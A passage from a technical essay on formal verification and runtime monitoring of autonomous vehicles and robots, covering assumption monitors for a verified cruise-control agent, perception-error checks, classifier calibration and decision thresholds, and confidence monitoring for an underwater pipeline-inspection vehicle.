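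An error of existence is a miss or a false alarm. After the San Francisco impact, the software had no belief that anybody was under the car, so no rule triggered by that belief could have helped. A designer could instead let the car move off only if it believes that the space beneath it is clear, as the verified cruise control accelerates only if it believes it is safe. AJPF could prove that an agent follows such a rule, but the proof would give little assurance if the perception software reported "clear" whenever it detected nothing, which is how the rescue robot recorded an occupied square as empty.

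Errors about an object's history are harder to catch because each belief can look reasonable by itself. For most of the last five seconds in Tempe, the software's beliefs described either a stationary object outside the car's path or a vehicle in the next lane, and continuing to drive is defensible in both cases. The danger was apparent only from the sequence of positions, which the software had stopped using.

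A BDI agent can keep some history of its own, because its beliefs persist until something removes them. After a collision, it could add *struck(pedestrian)* and keep that belief until a remote operator confirms that the person is clear of the car. AJPF could check that no plan deletes the belief early or moves the car while the agent holds it. In San Francisco, this safeguard would have required only that the software register contact with a pedestrian, which it apparently did.

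Tempe is more difficult because the agent depends on the association step to identify the "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds and the "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds as the same object. If the perception layer presents each reclassified object as a new one, the agent receives a series of unrelated objects, each appearing briefly and seeming to stand still. A checker that tries every sequence of inputs will include this one, but nothing in the sequence indicates that the objects are one person crossing the road. A runtime monitor could at least report that a classification had changed several times within two seconds, without determining which label, if any, was right.

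## A cruise control that checks its assumptions while driving

A runtime monitor needs a precise description of what to report. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) write down the assumptions under which they verified a cruise-control agent and generate a monitor from them. The monitor reports any input that those assumptions rule out.

### Leaving inputs out of the proof

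The agent closely resembles the cruise control that Dennis and colleagues had verified, and receives the same four beliefs about safety, the speed limit and the driver's two pedals. Each belief can be present or absent, so there are 16 combinations. With an unstructured environment model, the checker tries all of them every time the agent requests input.

A structured environment model leaves out some combinations of inputs. Ferrando and colleagues assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which leaves 10 of the 16 combinations. The difference grows as the run continues, because every combination starts another branch. Three inputs in a row allow 4,096 sequences without the assumptions and 1,000 with them.

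The drawback is that the checker never examines the excluded cases. A cruise control that crashed whenever the driver pressed both pedals would pass this check but fail the first time a real driver pressed both.

### One description for the checker and the monitor

The team writes its assumptions as trace expressions, which define the sequences of events that may occur. An event is the addition or removal of a belief, or an action by the agent. In the notation, *e : T* means that event *e* happens and *T* follows, ∨ offers a choice, · joins two sequences, and ε is the empty sequence. The assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe takes three expressions. This version, with simplified names, comes from a longer treatment, *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021):

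```
Unsafe   = (+safe : Clear)
           ∨ ((-driver_accelerates : ε) ∨ (-safe : ε)) · Unsafe
Clear    = (+driver_accelerates : Pressing)
           ∨ (-safe : Unsafe)
           ∨ ((+safe : ε) ∨ (-driver_accelerates : ε)) · Clear
Pressing = (-driver_accelerates : Clear)
           ∨ ((+driver_accelerates : ε) ∨ (+safe : ε)) · Pressing
```

The car holds neither belief in *Unsafe*, only *safe* in *Clear*, and both in *Pressing*. The alternatives that lead back to the same name cover events that don't change the car's beliefs, such as adding a belief it already has.

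If the monitor is in *Unsafe* and the road ahead clears, the abstraction engine adds *safe*. This matches the alternative *+safe : Clear*, so the monitor moves to *Clear*. If the driver then presses the accelerator, the monitor moves to *Pressing*. But *Unsafe* has no alternative that begins with *+driver_accelerates*, so if the driver presses the accelerator while the monitor is still in that state, it reports a violation and prints the event and the current expression.

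*Pressing* has no alternative for *-safe*, so if another car cuts in while the driver is accelerating, the monitor reports a violation immediately, even if the driver releases the pedal half a second later. The formal assumption is therefore stricter than the English sentence, because it requires the driver to release the pedal before the belief *safe* disappears.

A translator works out which sets of beliefs satisfy the assumptions and writes the checker's Java environment, which supplies those beliefs. While the car drives, a Prolog program holds the current trace expression and updates it after each event. Each update took about half a millisecond in the 2021 tests. By then, users could write "when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe" and a compiler would produce the trace expression, which they previously had to write by hand.

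The method works only if the checker's environment includes everything the monitor permits. As printed in the 2018 paper, the formula for the checker's belief sets requires exactly one belief from each mutually exclusive pair to be present. Read literally, the formula prevents the checker from ever trying a moment when the driver touches neither pedal, although the monitor allows it. This is probably a slip, and the 2021 formula allows the case. But Ferrando and colleagues still list as future work a proof that the environment and the monitor always match.

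### A proof that depended on the driver

The team checked this property of the cruise control:

□(B safe → □◇(B safe ∨ B braking))

The property requires that, once the car has believed that it is safe, it must keep returning to a state where it believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. The agent adds the belief *braking* itself, just before it sends the brake command, so the property does not show that the brakes work.

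Without assumptions, AJPF needed 4,906 states and 32 minutes 17 seconds to verify the property. With them, it needed 1,677 states and 8 minutes 22 seconds. The absolute figures vary between publications. A preliminary report, *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), gives 949 states without assumptions and 355 with them, and the 2021 paper gives 7,378 and 2,947. In all three, verification with assumptions needed between 34% and 40% as many states as verification without them.

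The original agent ignores the accelerator when it believes acceleration is unsafe, and it brakes even if the driver is pressing the pedal. Many people think an autonomous car should not override the driver in this way, so the researchers then removed both restrictions. The property is false for the altered agent, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation can stop the car from ever braking. The check failed with the unstructured model, but it succeeded with the structured model because the checker never tried such a driver.

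In a motorway simulator, where the driver could accelerate at any time, the altered agent could crash. The monitor did nothing to prevent the crash, but it logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, reporting that the proof no longer applied.

An assumption can also be wrong without anybody noticing. In 2021 the team replaced the rule about pressing both pedals with the assumption that the car believes the driver has accelerated before it believes it is at the speed limit. They explain that a car must have accelerated to reach the limit. But this agent accelerates by itself, and its main plan for doing so applies only when the driver is *not* accelerating. The rule therefore excludes runs in which the cruise control reaches the limit without the driver's help, as it is designed to do, and a monitor would report a violation the first time that happened.

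### A rover whose mast does not open

For some agents, the check finishes only with assumptions. The 2021 paper includes a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover, in which an agent patrols four waypoints and operates a mast and an arm. The environment can supply eight beliefs, in 256 possible combinations. AJPF ran out of memory when it tried them all. With assumptions, it verified a property about the patrol in 51 seconds, using 10,438 states.

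One assumption is that the command to open the mast causes the belief that the mast is open. The researchers made the simulated mast fail, so that this belief never arrived. The monitor reported a violation only when the agent issued its next command, to turn the wheels, because until then the belief could still have arrived. These expressions contain no deadlines, so if the agent had kept waiting for the mast, the monitor would not have reported a violation.

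The test worked because the belief depended on feedback from the simulated mast. If the agent had added the belief when it sent the command, as the Safe-ROS agent does with *stopped*, the monitor would have received a normal sequence.

### False beliefs that look normal

The monitor receives the statements that the abstraction engine delivers to the agent, and the agent's actions. It has no other information about the road. Suppose the driver is accelerating and neither belief was present beforehand. There are four cases, depending on whether the road is clear and whether perception is right:

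| Road ahead | Perception | Belief *safe* | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Correct | Present | Silent |
| Car too close | Misses the car | Present | Silent |
| Car too close | Correct | Absent | Reports a violation |
| Clear | False alarm | Absent | Reports a violation |

The monitor does not check the assumption that the sensor is correct, so it cannot distinguish a clear road from a missed car, or a real hazard from a false alarm. When the sensor misses a car, the monitor also fails to warn about the driver's unsafe acceleration, which is its purpose. As long as the monitor is silent and the checker's environment matches the assumptions, the agent's inputs have stayed within what the checker explored.

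The San Francisco robotaxi's false belief was of this kind. A side collision with a pedestrian is possible, so no rule against impossible combinations would have excluded the belief. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that they have not dealt with noise and uncertainty in how beliefs form.

### Rules about objects and motion

A monitor can catch more if it also reads the perception layer's detailed output, before the abstraction engine reduces it to a few statements. This output usually lists, for each camera frame, the detected objects with their classes, scores, tracking identities and bounding boxes (the rectangles drawn around them). Timed Quality Temporal Logic, published in 2018, lets engineers write rules about these objects and compare them between frames. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a monitor that checks such rules live, in an extended version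 of the logic that also covers the boxes. They give two examples:

- If an object has a score above 0.8 and is away from the edges of the image, it must also have been in the previous frame, with a score above 0.7.
- An object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%.

The persistence rule can reveal when a detector loses an object and finds it again. It also raises false alarms, because a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van really appears in the middle of the image. The overlap rule limits how fast things can move. If a box represents a person half a metre wide, it can shift sideways by up to 35 centimetres between frames. At ten frames per second, with a stationary camera, that allows 3.5 metres per second, so the rule would flag a sprinter but miss a slow-moving false detection.

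Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the monitor in a driving simulator, with a cyclist on a dark road and a partly hidden pedestrian. With ten objects in view, each rule took less than a millisecond per frame to check. They measured only computing time, so the experiment doesn't show how many perception errors the rules catch.

Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence on that in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*. They extended the logic with richer spatial rules, for use on recordings. Under one rule, if a confidently detected object disappears when it isn't near the edge of the image, another object must be hiding it. They used this rule to check the labels in KITTI, a public collection of driving data, and found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of 21 recordings without needing correct answers for comparison.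 But the rule has a loophole, because it treats overlapping boxes as evidence that one object hides another. The Nissan beside the pedestrian in San Francisco might have satisfied it.

Another of their rules requires every new object to receive a class within a second and then keep it. They cite the Tempe crash as a reason for such a rule, and a live monitor could have reported the changing labels there while the car still had just enough room to stop. But the rule needs a tracker that gives the pedestrian a single identity throughout. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest matching overlapping boxes if identities are unreliable, but their formula also requires the classes to match, so it cannot detect a change of class. *Spatio-Temporal Grounding of Large Language Models from Perception Streams* (2026) notes a similar gap in an existing search tool for driving data, which could not find frames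 showing "the same pedestrian" five times in a row.

In Tempe, checking motion might have been more useful than checking labels. A monitor that kept its own record of the pedestrian's positions could have reported that she was moving whenever the software predicted she would stay still.

All these rules apply only to objects that the perception layer has detected at least once. If it never detects a pedestrian, there is no box that could vanish or jump, so catching the miss takes a second source of information. An engineer could require a detected object wherever lidar returns a cluster of points, but this fails when both sensors miss the same thing. *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* (2026) describes a monitor that queries outside sources such as geospatial databases, whose errors have little to do with the car's cameras. However, a map doesn't show pedestrians, and it can be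 wrong, as Cruise's was about the outermost lane.

### Monitoring the image itself

The newest logic in this line uses vectors instead of lists of objects. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a pretrained network turns each camera image into a vector, called an embedding. Similar scenes tend to get nearby vectors. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, such as a robot gripper that is not holding an object, and the monitor treats the situation as present when the current vector is close enough to that of a reference image. In the gripper example, the limit is a distance of 0.409. Over four frames the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the monitor reports a change at the fourth frame, when the gripper has grasped the object.

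Such a monitor could contradict a false belief, because it doesn't depend on the classifier that produced it. But it also makes errors. In a simple simulated navigation task, it detected 83% of the moments when the vehicle was at its goal, and 87% of its reports were right. A more cautious threshold raised the share it detected to 93%, but only 79% of its reports were then right. On recordings of real robots, it did much better than Qwen2-VL-2B, but that is a small vision-language model from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

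Kapoor and colleagues note that the method works poorly when the network gives similar vectors to situations that differ in important ways. A pedestrian far down a road changes few pixels, so an empty road and an occupied one could be hard to tell apart. Other monitors check for unusual activity inside the classifier's own network, or output a probability that an assumption holds instead of a yes or no.

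### What to do after a violation

Dennis lists three responses: log the violation for later analysis, hand control to a human operator, or enter a fail-safe mode. She leaves the choice open.

Logging a violation suits testing, because the developers can correct the assumption, generate a new environment, verify the agent again and repeat the test. On a public road, the log can help later cars but not the one that recorded it. Logging alone is also hard to justify because the proof doesn't start to apply again when the inputs return to normal. The violation may have put the agent into a state that the checker never explored.

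Handing over control requires a person who is ready and better informed than the agent. In the simulated crash, the driver caused the violation by pressing the accelerator, and already had control. In Tempe, the operator was looking at her phone, and in Austin, a remote agent gave the car the false information about the school bus.

A fail-safe mode avoids relying on a person, but it needs to be safe even when the car's beliefs are wrong. Cruise's software pulled over after a collision to get out of traffic, but a false belief made that dangerous. Frequent false alarms also create pressure to weaken the response, as Uber did by adding a one-second delay. Some violations are harmless. Ferrando and colleagues note that a driver who presses both pedals may cause no danger, but they leave it to later work to tell harmless violations from serious ones.

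A sensible fallback would be an agent verified without the assumption that has just failed. The original cruise control qualifies because it passed the check with all 16 combinations, although it would override the driver. But starting it at the moment of the violation would not work. It brakes when it loses the belief *safe*, and when a driver accelerates in an unsafe situation, that belief is already gone. The agent would wait for *safe* to return and never brake. Its verified property would still hold, because the property covers only runs in which the agent has believed *safe* at some point. The designer would need to add a plan that brakes if the fallback starts without that belief, and also verify the switch between the two agents.

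## A pedestrian detector whose score becomes a yes-or-no belief

A runtime monitor checks beliefs the agent already holds. When a belief comes from a neural classifier, the rule that turns the classifier's score into a belief determines how often the agent will have false positives and false negatives.

Take a car with a camera and a detector that gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for a pedestrian in the car's path. The abstraction engine adds the belief *pedestrian_ahead* when the score reaches a threshold, and removes it when the score falls below. The agent has two plans:

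```
+!drive : { B pedestrian_ahead }   ←  perf(brake)
+!drive : { ~B pedestrian_ahead }  ←  perf(continue)
```

AJPF can verify that this agent brakes whenever it believes a pedestrian is ahead, but the proof is the same for every threshold, as with the rescue robot's sensor.

### A threshold from the costs of the two errors

Suppose for now that the score is a true probability *p* that a pedestrian is there. Braking is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and then costs C_fa, the cost of a false alarm. Continuing is a mistake with probability *p*, and then costs C_miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. On average, braking costs no more than continuing when

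(1 − p) × C_fa ≤ p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. This applies the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected loss.

Such a low threshold produces many false alarms by design. In the earlier example of a camera and a radar, this agent would brake whenever both sensors reported a detection, although at least five in six of those joint reports are false. An engineer who finds that unacceptable considers a miss less than 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

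Engineers often choose a threshold without stating any costs. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) write the same rule as 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms one would accept to avoid one miss. The software that runs their detector, YOLOv8x, has a default threshold of 0.25, which would be correct for λ = 3 if scores were probabilities. Engineers also commonly pick the threshold with the best F1 score, a measure that balances the share of real objects found against the share of detections that are right. In their data, this threshold corresponded to a λ of about 1.8, which treats a missed pedestrian as less than twice as bad as a needless slowdown, and few people would want a car to do that.

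### When scores are not probabilities

Suppose the detector gives "clear" a score of 0.99 and "pedestrian" a score of 0.01. This is exactly at the threshold, where braking and continuing should have the same expected loss. If a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed pedestrian therefore has a loss of 99. But suppose that roads with this score are clear only 90% of the time, so the detector is wrong ten times as often as its score implies. Continuing then has an expected loss of 0.10 × 99 = 9.9, and braking has an expected loss of 0.90 × 1 = 0.9. With a pedestrian score just under 0.01, the agent continues, even though continuing has eleven times the expected loss of braking.

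A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y is the true class and P̂ is the score. Of all the predictions scored 0.8, for example, 80% should be right.

Nobody can check this for every possible score with a finite number of images. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of predictions that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

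ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |share right − average score|

If 800 of 1,000 predictions have an average score of 0.99 and are right 90% of the time, and the other 200 have an average score of 0.70 and are right 70% of the time, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.072, or 7.2%.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that scores are accurate near 0.99, where the agent's decision changes. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, so their top bin covers every score above 0.933, and the average over that range can be accurate even if scores near 0.99 are not. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, also warn that the choice of bins can affect the result. And because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, it doesn't distinguish scores for "clear" that are too high, which cause misses, from scores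 that are too low, which cause needless braking.

### Temperature scaling

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that newer, deeper networks were often badly overconfident. A 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 categories had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for a five-layer network of an older design. They attribute this to training, which can still reduce the error measure by pushing the scores higher once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly.

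The correction they recommend, temperature scaling, adjusts the network's raw outputs, called logits, before they become scores:

1. Run the network on labelled images that it did not train on, and record the logits *z* for each class.
2. Divide every logit by the same positive number *T*, the temperature, and convert the results to scores with the softmax formula: the score for class *i* is e^(z_i/T) divided by the sum of e^(z_j/T) over all classes *j*.
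3. Find the *T* that minimises the average of −log(score of the correct class), which heavily penalises confident wrong answers.
4. Use that *T* for every new image.

In the pedestrian example, suppose the logits are 4.6 for "clear" and 0 for "pedestrian". Without scaling, the score for "clear" is e^4.6/(e^4.6 + 1) = 0.99. Dividing the logits by *T* = 2.1 lowers that score to 0.90 and raises the score for "pedestrian" from 0.01 to 0.10. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

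Dividing by *T* never changes which class has the highest score, so the network's accuracy stays the same. The agent's behaviour does change, because its threshold is 0.01 rather than 0.5. For a two-class detector, scaling with *T* = 2.1 and keeping the threshold at 0.01 has the same effect as leaving the scores alone and lowering the threshold to about 0.00006. Calibration lets an engineer calculate the threshold from how bad each kind of error is, but it doesn't make the detector better at telling a pedestrian from an empty road.

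The method also assumes the images used to choose *T* come from the same distribution as the images the network will process later. A car that leaves a sunny test area for a dark, wet road violates this assumption.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Temperature scaling still works well on familiar images. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), it reduced the ECE of a conventionally trained 50-layer network from 4.16% to 1.14%. Overconfidence is no longer the general rule, however, as Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) that several recent image classifiers give scores that are too low. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 9.4% to 1.6%, and that of the older, less accurate Vision Transformer from 3.8% to 2.1%.

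Changed conditions are harder to correct for. When Hekler and colleagues severely corrupted the test images, a temperature chosen on clean images left one recent network, EVA, worse calibrated than no correction did, by 1.8 percentage points at the second-highest severity and 3.4 at the highest. Corruption tends to raise scores relative to accuracy, and the network's original underconfidence had probably been offsetting this. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of networks for satellite images, temperature scaling barely changed the ECE under cloud cover, which went from 0.400 to 0.403.

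Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 classifiers and tested them on real changes, such as a different hospital scanner. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. Adding a few unrelated images to the calibration data also helped, but improving calibration under changed conditions often worsened it under familiar ones.

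For object detectors, calibration error is the gap between the scores of the reported boxes and the share of those boxes that match a real object. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured it on driving data for two detectors, one using cameras and the other lidar. They fitted each correction on ordinary data, separately for each class of object, then tested it on both ordinary and artificially corrupted data.

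| Correction | Camera | Camera, corrupted | Lidar | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 13.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Isotonic regression with a familiarity measure | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Isotonic regression replaces the single temperature with a rising step function that maps scores to observed frequencies. The correction in the bottom row also uses how closely the network's internal features for an object resemble those of objects in the training data. Every correction still reduced the error on corrupted data, but the remaining error was 1.7 to 3.8 times as large as on ordinary data.

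A detector can also keep a low calibration error while it misses more people. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The three YOLO models kept an expected calibration error (ECE) below 3% in all conditions, while DETR's ranged from 44% to 58%. But YOLO11m found 55% of the people in clear daytime scenes and only 36% at night, even though its ECE improved from 2.1% to 1.4%. ECE doesn't count missed people because they have no box and so no score. The day and night images came from different collections, so darkness may not explain the whole drop.

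Taylor and colleagues chose a threshold at which the detector missed at most 20% of objects in clear-day images. At the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold enough to restore the 20% limit at night produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. Even when the researchers kept every box that scored 0.001 or more, 11% to 18% of objects had no matching box.

They also trained a second model to convert the detector's outputs into calibrated probabilities. It was very accurate on data similar to its training set, but in fog, 17% of the boxes it assigned a probability near 9.1% were real objects. A threshold of 9.1% is correct when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so in fog the rule would discard boxes that it should keep.

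### What Gwendolen does with a missing belief

When the score is below the threshold, the abstraction engine doesn't add *pedestrian_ahead*, but it doesn't add a belief that the road is clear either. The guard ~B pedestrian_ahead still succeeds because, as Ferrando and colleagues note, Gwendolen interprets ~ as negation by failure, like the logic programming language Prolog. This means a negated statement counts as true whenever the agent cannot derive the statement itself.

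Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens (2017) point out that Ray Reiter independently developed a closely related idea for databases, the closed-world assumption. If an airline's timetable lists no flight to Oslo on Sunday, we can reasonably conclude that there isn't one, because the airline keeps the list complete. A detector's list of objects on the road is incomplete if it never reports one in ten of them.

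With the default threshold of 0.25, if the detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.24, the guard succeeds just as it would on an empty road. The score is lost at the threshold. *Gwendolen Semantics* (Dennis, 2017) describes an agent that stores each belief with a label for its source, either perception or the agent itself, and no number. The guard also succeeds if mud covers the lens, the detector has crashed, or the first image hasn't arrived yet.

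A threshold chosen carefully for one plan can be wrong for another that tests the same belief. Suppose the programmer reuses ~B pedestrian_ahead in a plan for driving past a stopped school bus, where a child may run out and a miss is 999 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. The correct threshold for this plan is 0.001. If the calibrated score is 0.009, the guard succeeds because the abstraction engine still uses 0.01, and the car drives past, with about nine times the expected loss of waiting. The error isn't visible in the agent's code because the threshold is in another program.

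### Ways to handle a doubtful score

Some designs give the agent a conformal prediction set or a graded belief instead of a yes-or-no belief. The remedies below keep ordinary Gwendolen beliefs.

The agent continues only if it believes that the road is clear (*road_clear*). If the detector crashes, the car then stops, as long as the abstraction engine removes the old belief when images stop arriving. To add *road_clear*, the engine needs evidence beyond a low pedestrian score, such as a recent image, a working camera and free space measured by lidar.

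The cruise-control agent of Ferrando and colleagues applies this remedy only partly. It decides whether it may accelerate with the rule *can_accelerate :- safe, ~driver_accelerates, ~driver_brakes*. The first condition requires a positive belief, but each of the other two holds whenever the agent lacks the corresponding belief. If the brake-pedal sensor fails, the agent may accelerate while the driver is braking.

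**A third value, "unknown".** This is useful if the agent has something sensible to do when it is unsure, such as slowing down. Suppose slowing down costs 0.1 units on a clear road and 9 units on average when there is a pedestrian, because the car may still hit someone at low speed. Braking costs 1 unit on a clear road and nothing when there is a pedestrian, and continuing costs nothing and 99 units respectively. Comparing the expected costs gives two thresholds:

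- Below 0.11%, continuing is cheapest.
- Between 0.11% and 9.1%, slowing down is cheapest.
- Above 9.1%, braking is cheapest.

The single threshold of 0.01 lies inside the middle band, so an agent that can only brake or continue incurs a higher loss than necessary in all these doubtful cases.

One way to program the third value is to have the engine send an explicit belief *unknown*, but a crashed detector would not send that either. It is safer to use the beliefs *pedestrian_ahead* and *road_clear*, and have the agent slow down when it holds neither. Negation by failure then makes the agent cautious when information is missing.

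With two-threshold hysteresis, the engine adds *pedestrian_ahead* when the score reaches 0.01 and removes it only when the score drops below 0.005. If four successive images score 0.012, 0.009, 0.011 and 0.008, the belief persists throughout, whereas a single threshold of 0.01 would make it appear and disappear twice, and the car would alternate between braking and continuing. The satellite's fuel-pressure rule lacks this protection because it has only one threshold. Hysteresis also makes false alarms last longer, and it doesn't help detect a pedestrian whose score never reaches the upper threshold.

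**Voting over frames.** The engine adds the belief when at least two of the last three frames pass the threshold. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the vote fails with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7%. If the misses always coincide, the vote fails 5% of the time, and three frames are no better than one. If half of the misses come from a cause that affects all three frames and the rest are independent, the figure is 2.7%. Voting can even make things worse. If misses only ever came in pairs, with two of the three frames failing 7.5% of the time, each frame would still have a 5% miss rate on average, but the vote would fail 7.5% of the time.

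Real misses in successive frames are probably closer to coinciding than to being independent, because three frames span a fraction of a second and weather, as Taylor and colleagues observe, persists for minutes. Voting will not detect an object that gets no box at any threshold. It also delays the response to somebody who steps out, because the engine must wait for a second positive frame. At ten frames per second and 45 mph, the car travels another two metres in that time.

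### What each remedy adds to the verification

Each extra belief enlarges AJPF's search.

| Design | Combinations per input | Sequences of three inputs | New requirement to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *pedestrian_ahead* only | 2 | 8 | None |
| *pedestrian_ahead* and *road_clear* | 4 | 64 | Continue only if the road is believed clear |
| Three separate beliefs, including *unknown* | 8 | 512 | Slow down if *unknown* |
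| Three beliefs, exactly one at a time | 3 | 27 | Slow down if *unknown* |
| Hysteresis or voting in the abstraction engine | 2 | 8 | None |

In the design with two beliefs, the agent can believe both that there is a pedestrian and that the road is clear. As with the obstacle and path beliefs, the checker will report a violation if the wrong plan takes priority. By default, Gwendolen takes the first applicable plan in the program. A team that excluded the contradictory case, or assumed exactly one belief at a time, would need a runtime monitor to check that assumption.

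Another risk of an explicit *unknown* belief is that a programmer adds it to the abstraction engine but forgets to write a plan for it. If no plan responds to a newly added belief, Gwendolen ignores the event, so the agent carries on with what it was doing and the programmer gets no error message. AJPF would find the omission only if somebody had written down the requirement that the agent slow down.

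Hysteresis and voting do not change the agent's proof, because the agent still receives the same single belief. Both are small programs that a team could verify separately, as the Safe-ROS team did for its speed-command filter using Dafny. Such a proof could establish that the engine adds the belief after two positive frames out of three. Testing has to measure how often a real pedestrian produces those two positive frames. The test must record misses over consecutive frames together, because a 5% miss rate for single frames is compatible with a vote failure rate anywhere from almost zero to 7.5%.

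## An underwater vehicle that estimates whether its proof still applies

A detector's score can also help to judge whether a proof applies at a given moment, without first being converted into a yes-or-no belief. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose this in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, for an unmanned underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the ocean floor. The cruise-control monitor reports inputs that the proof's assumptions rule out, but it can't detect a false input that is plausible. The underwater vehicle's monitors estimate the probability that each assumption holds, including those about perception.

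### What the proof needs

The vehicle must follow the pipeline at a constant distance and keep a set separation from any obstacle without losing the pipeline. It has three learned components. A detector finds obstacles in the forward sonar image and estimates the distance to the nearest one. A perception network estimates the distance and heading to the pipeline from a side-looking sonar. A neural-network controller turns these estimates into steering commands. The vehicle has no BDI agent, but its controller relies on the estimates much as an agent relies on beliefs.

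The researchers modelled the vehicle and its surroundings, and used a tool called Verisig to compute all the states the model could reach. The result concerns where the vehicle goes, whereas AJPF's proofs concern what an agent believes. But the perception network was too complex to include in the model, so the team assumed that its readings were accurate to within a fixed error. They list six assumptions:

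- **A1:** The vehicle's true state is one of the starting states that the verification covered.
- **A2:** The vehicle moves as the model predicts.
- **A3:** The error in the distance to an obstacle is bounded.
- **A4:** The errors in the distance and heading to the pipeline are bounded.
- **A5:** The detector misses no obstacles.
- **A6:** The detector raises no false alarms.

A3, for example, means |D_T − D_O| ≤ ε, where D_T is the true distance, D_O is the distance the detector reports, and ε is the largest error allowed. This is easier to satisfy than a requirement for exact readings, but Ruchkin and colleagues still expect violations. Dust in the water can degrade the sonar images, and a strong current can change how the vehicle responds to commands.

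### Turning the assumptions into a formula

The simplest condition for safety is that all six assumptions hold, but this is stricter than necessary. If the detector reports no obstacle, for instance, the controller doesn't use the distance to one, so A3 is irrelevant. The researchers consider what would happen if each assumption failed, as engineers do in a hazard analysis, and arrive at this condition:

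(no obstacle reported ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ A5) ∨ (obstacle reported ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6)

The printed formula swaps A5 and A6, which contradicts the paper's explanation. This error would be serious in software because a detector that reports nothing can't be raising a false alarm. The monitor would check an assumption that can't fail at that moment and would not check for a missed obstacle.

As with the rescue robot's sensor premise, the probability that this condition holds is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe. The two can differ a lot, because a violated assumption doesn't always cause harm. If the condition holds with probability 0.86, and the vehicle stays safe in 70% of the remaining cases, the probability of safety is 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.70 = 0.958. Ruchkin and colleagues warn that a conservative estimate may cause false alarms.

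A monitor can cover only the assumptions somebody has written down. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance and labelled them by subject. Only 8.5% of the labels concerned sensing or perception, compared with 53.8% for modelling. Perception's share was smaller for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees, although perception errors can make a vehicle unsafe.

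### Estimating whether an assumption holds

No monitor can check A3 directly, because the vehicle never observes the true distance. Ruchkin and colleagues planned to monitor the perception assumptions with calibrated network scores, and to monitor A2 by testing statistically whether the vehicle's responses to commands fit the motion model. They recommend monitoring all the assumptions about one component together, since a single blurry image can both make the vehicle miss an obstacle and make its distance estimate meaningless.

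Another source of evidence is an out-of-distribution detector, which measures how much an input differs from the training data. One common design uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so the reconstruction error indicates how unusual an image is. The detector compares this error with the errors on held-out ordinary images. If 3 of 99 ordinary images have errors at least as large, the new image gets a value of (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes monitors that use comparisons of this kind, and its test systems include an underwater vehicle.

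A value of 0.04 means that few ordinary images look this unusual. It is not the probability that the network's reading is right, so an engineer still has to measure how often readings are wrong at each level of unfamiliarity.

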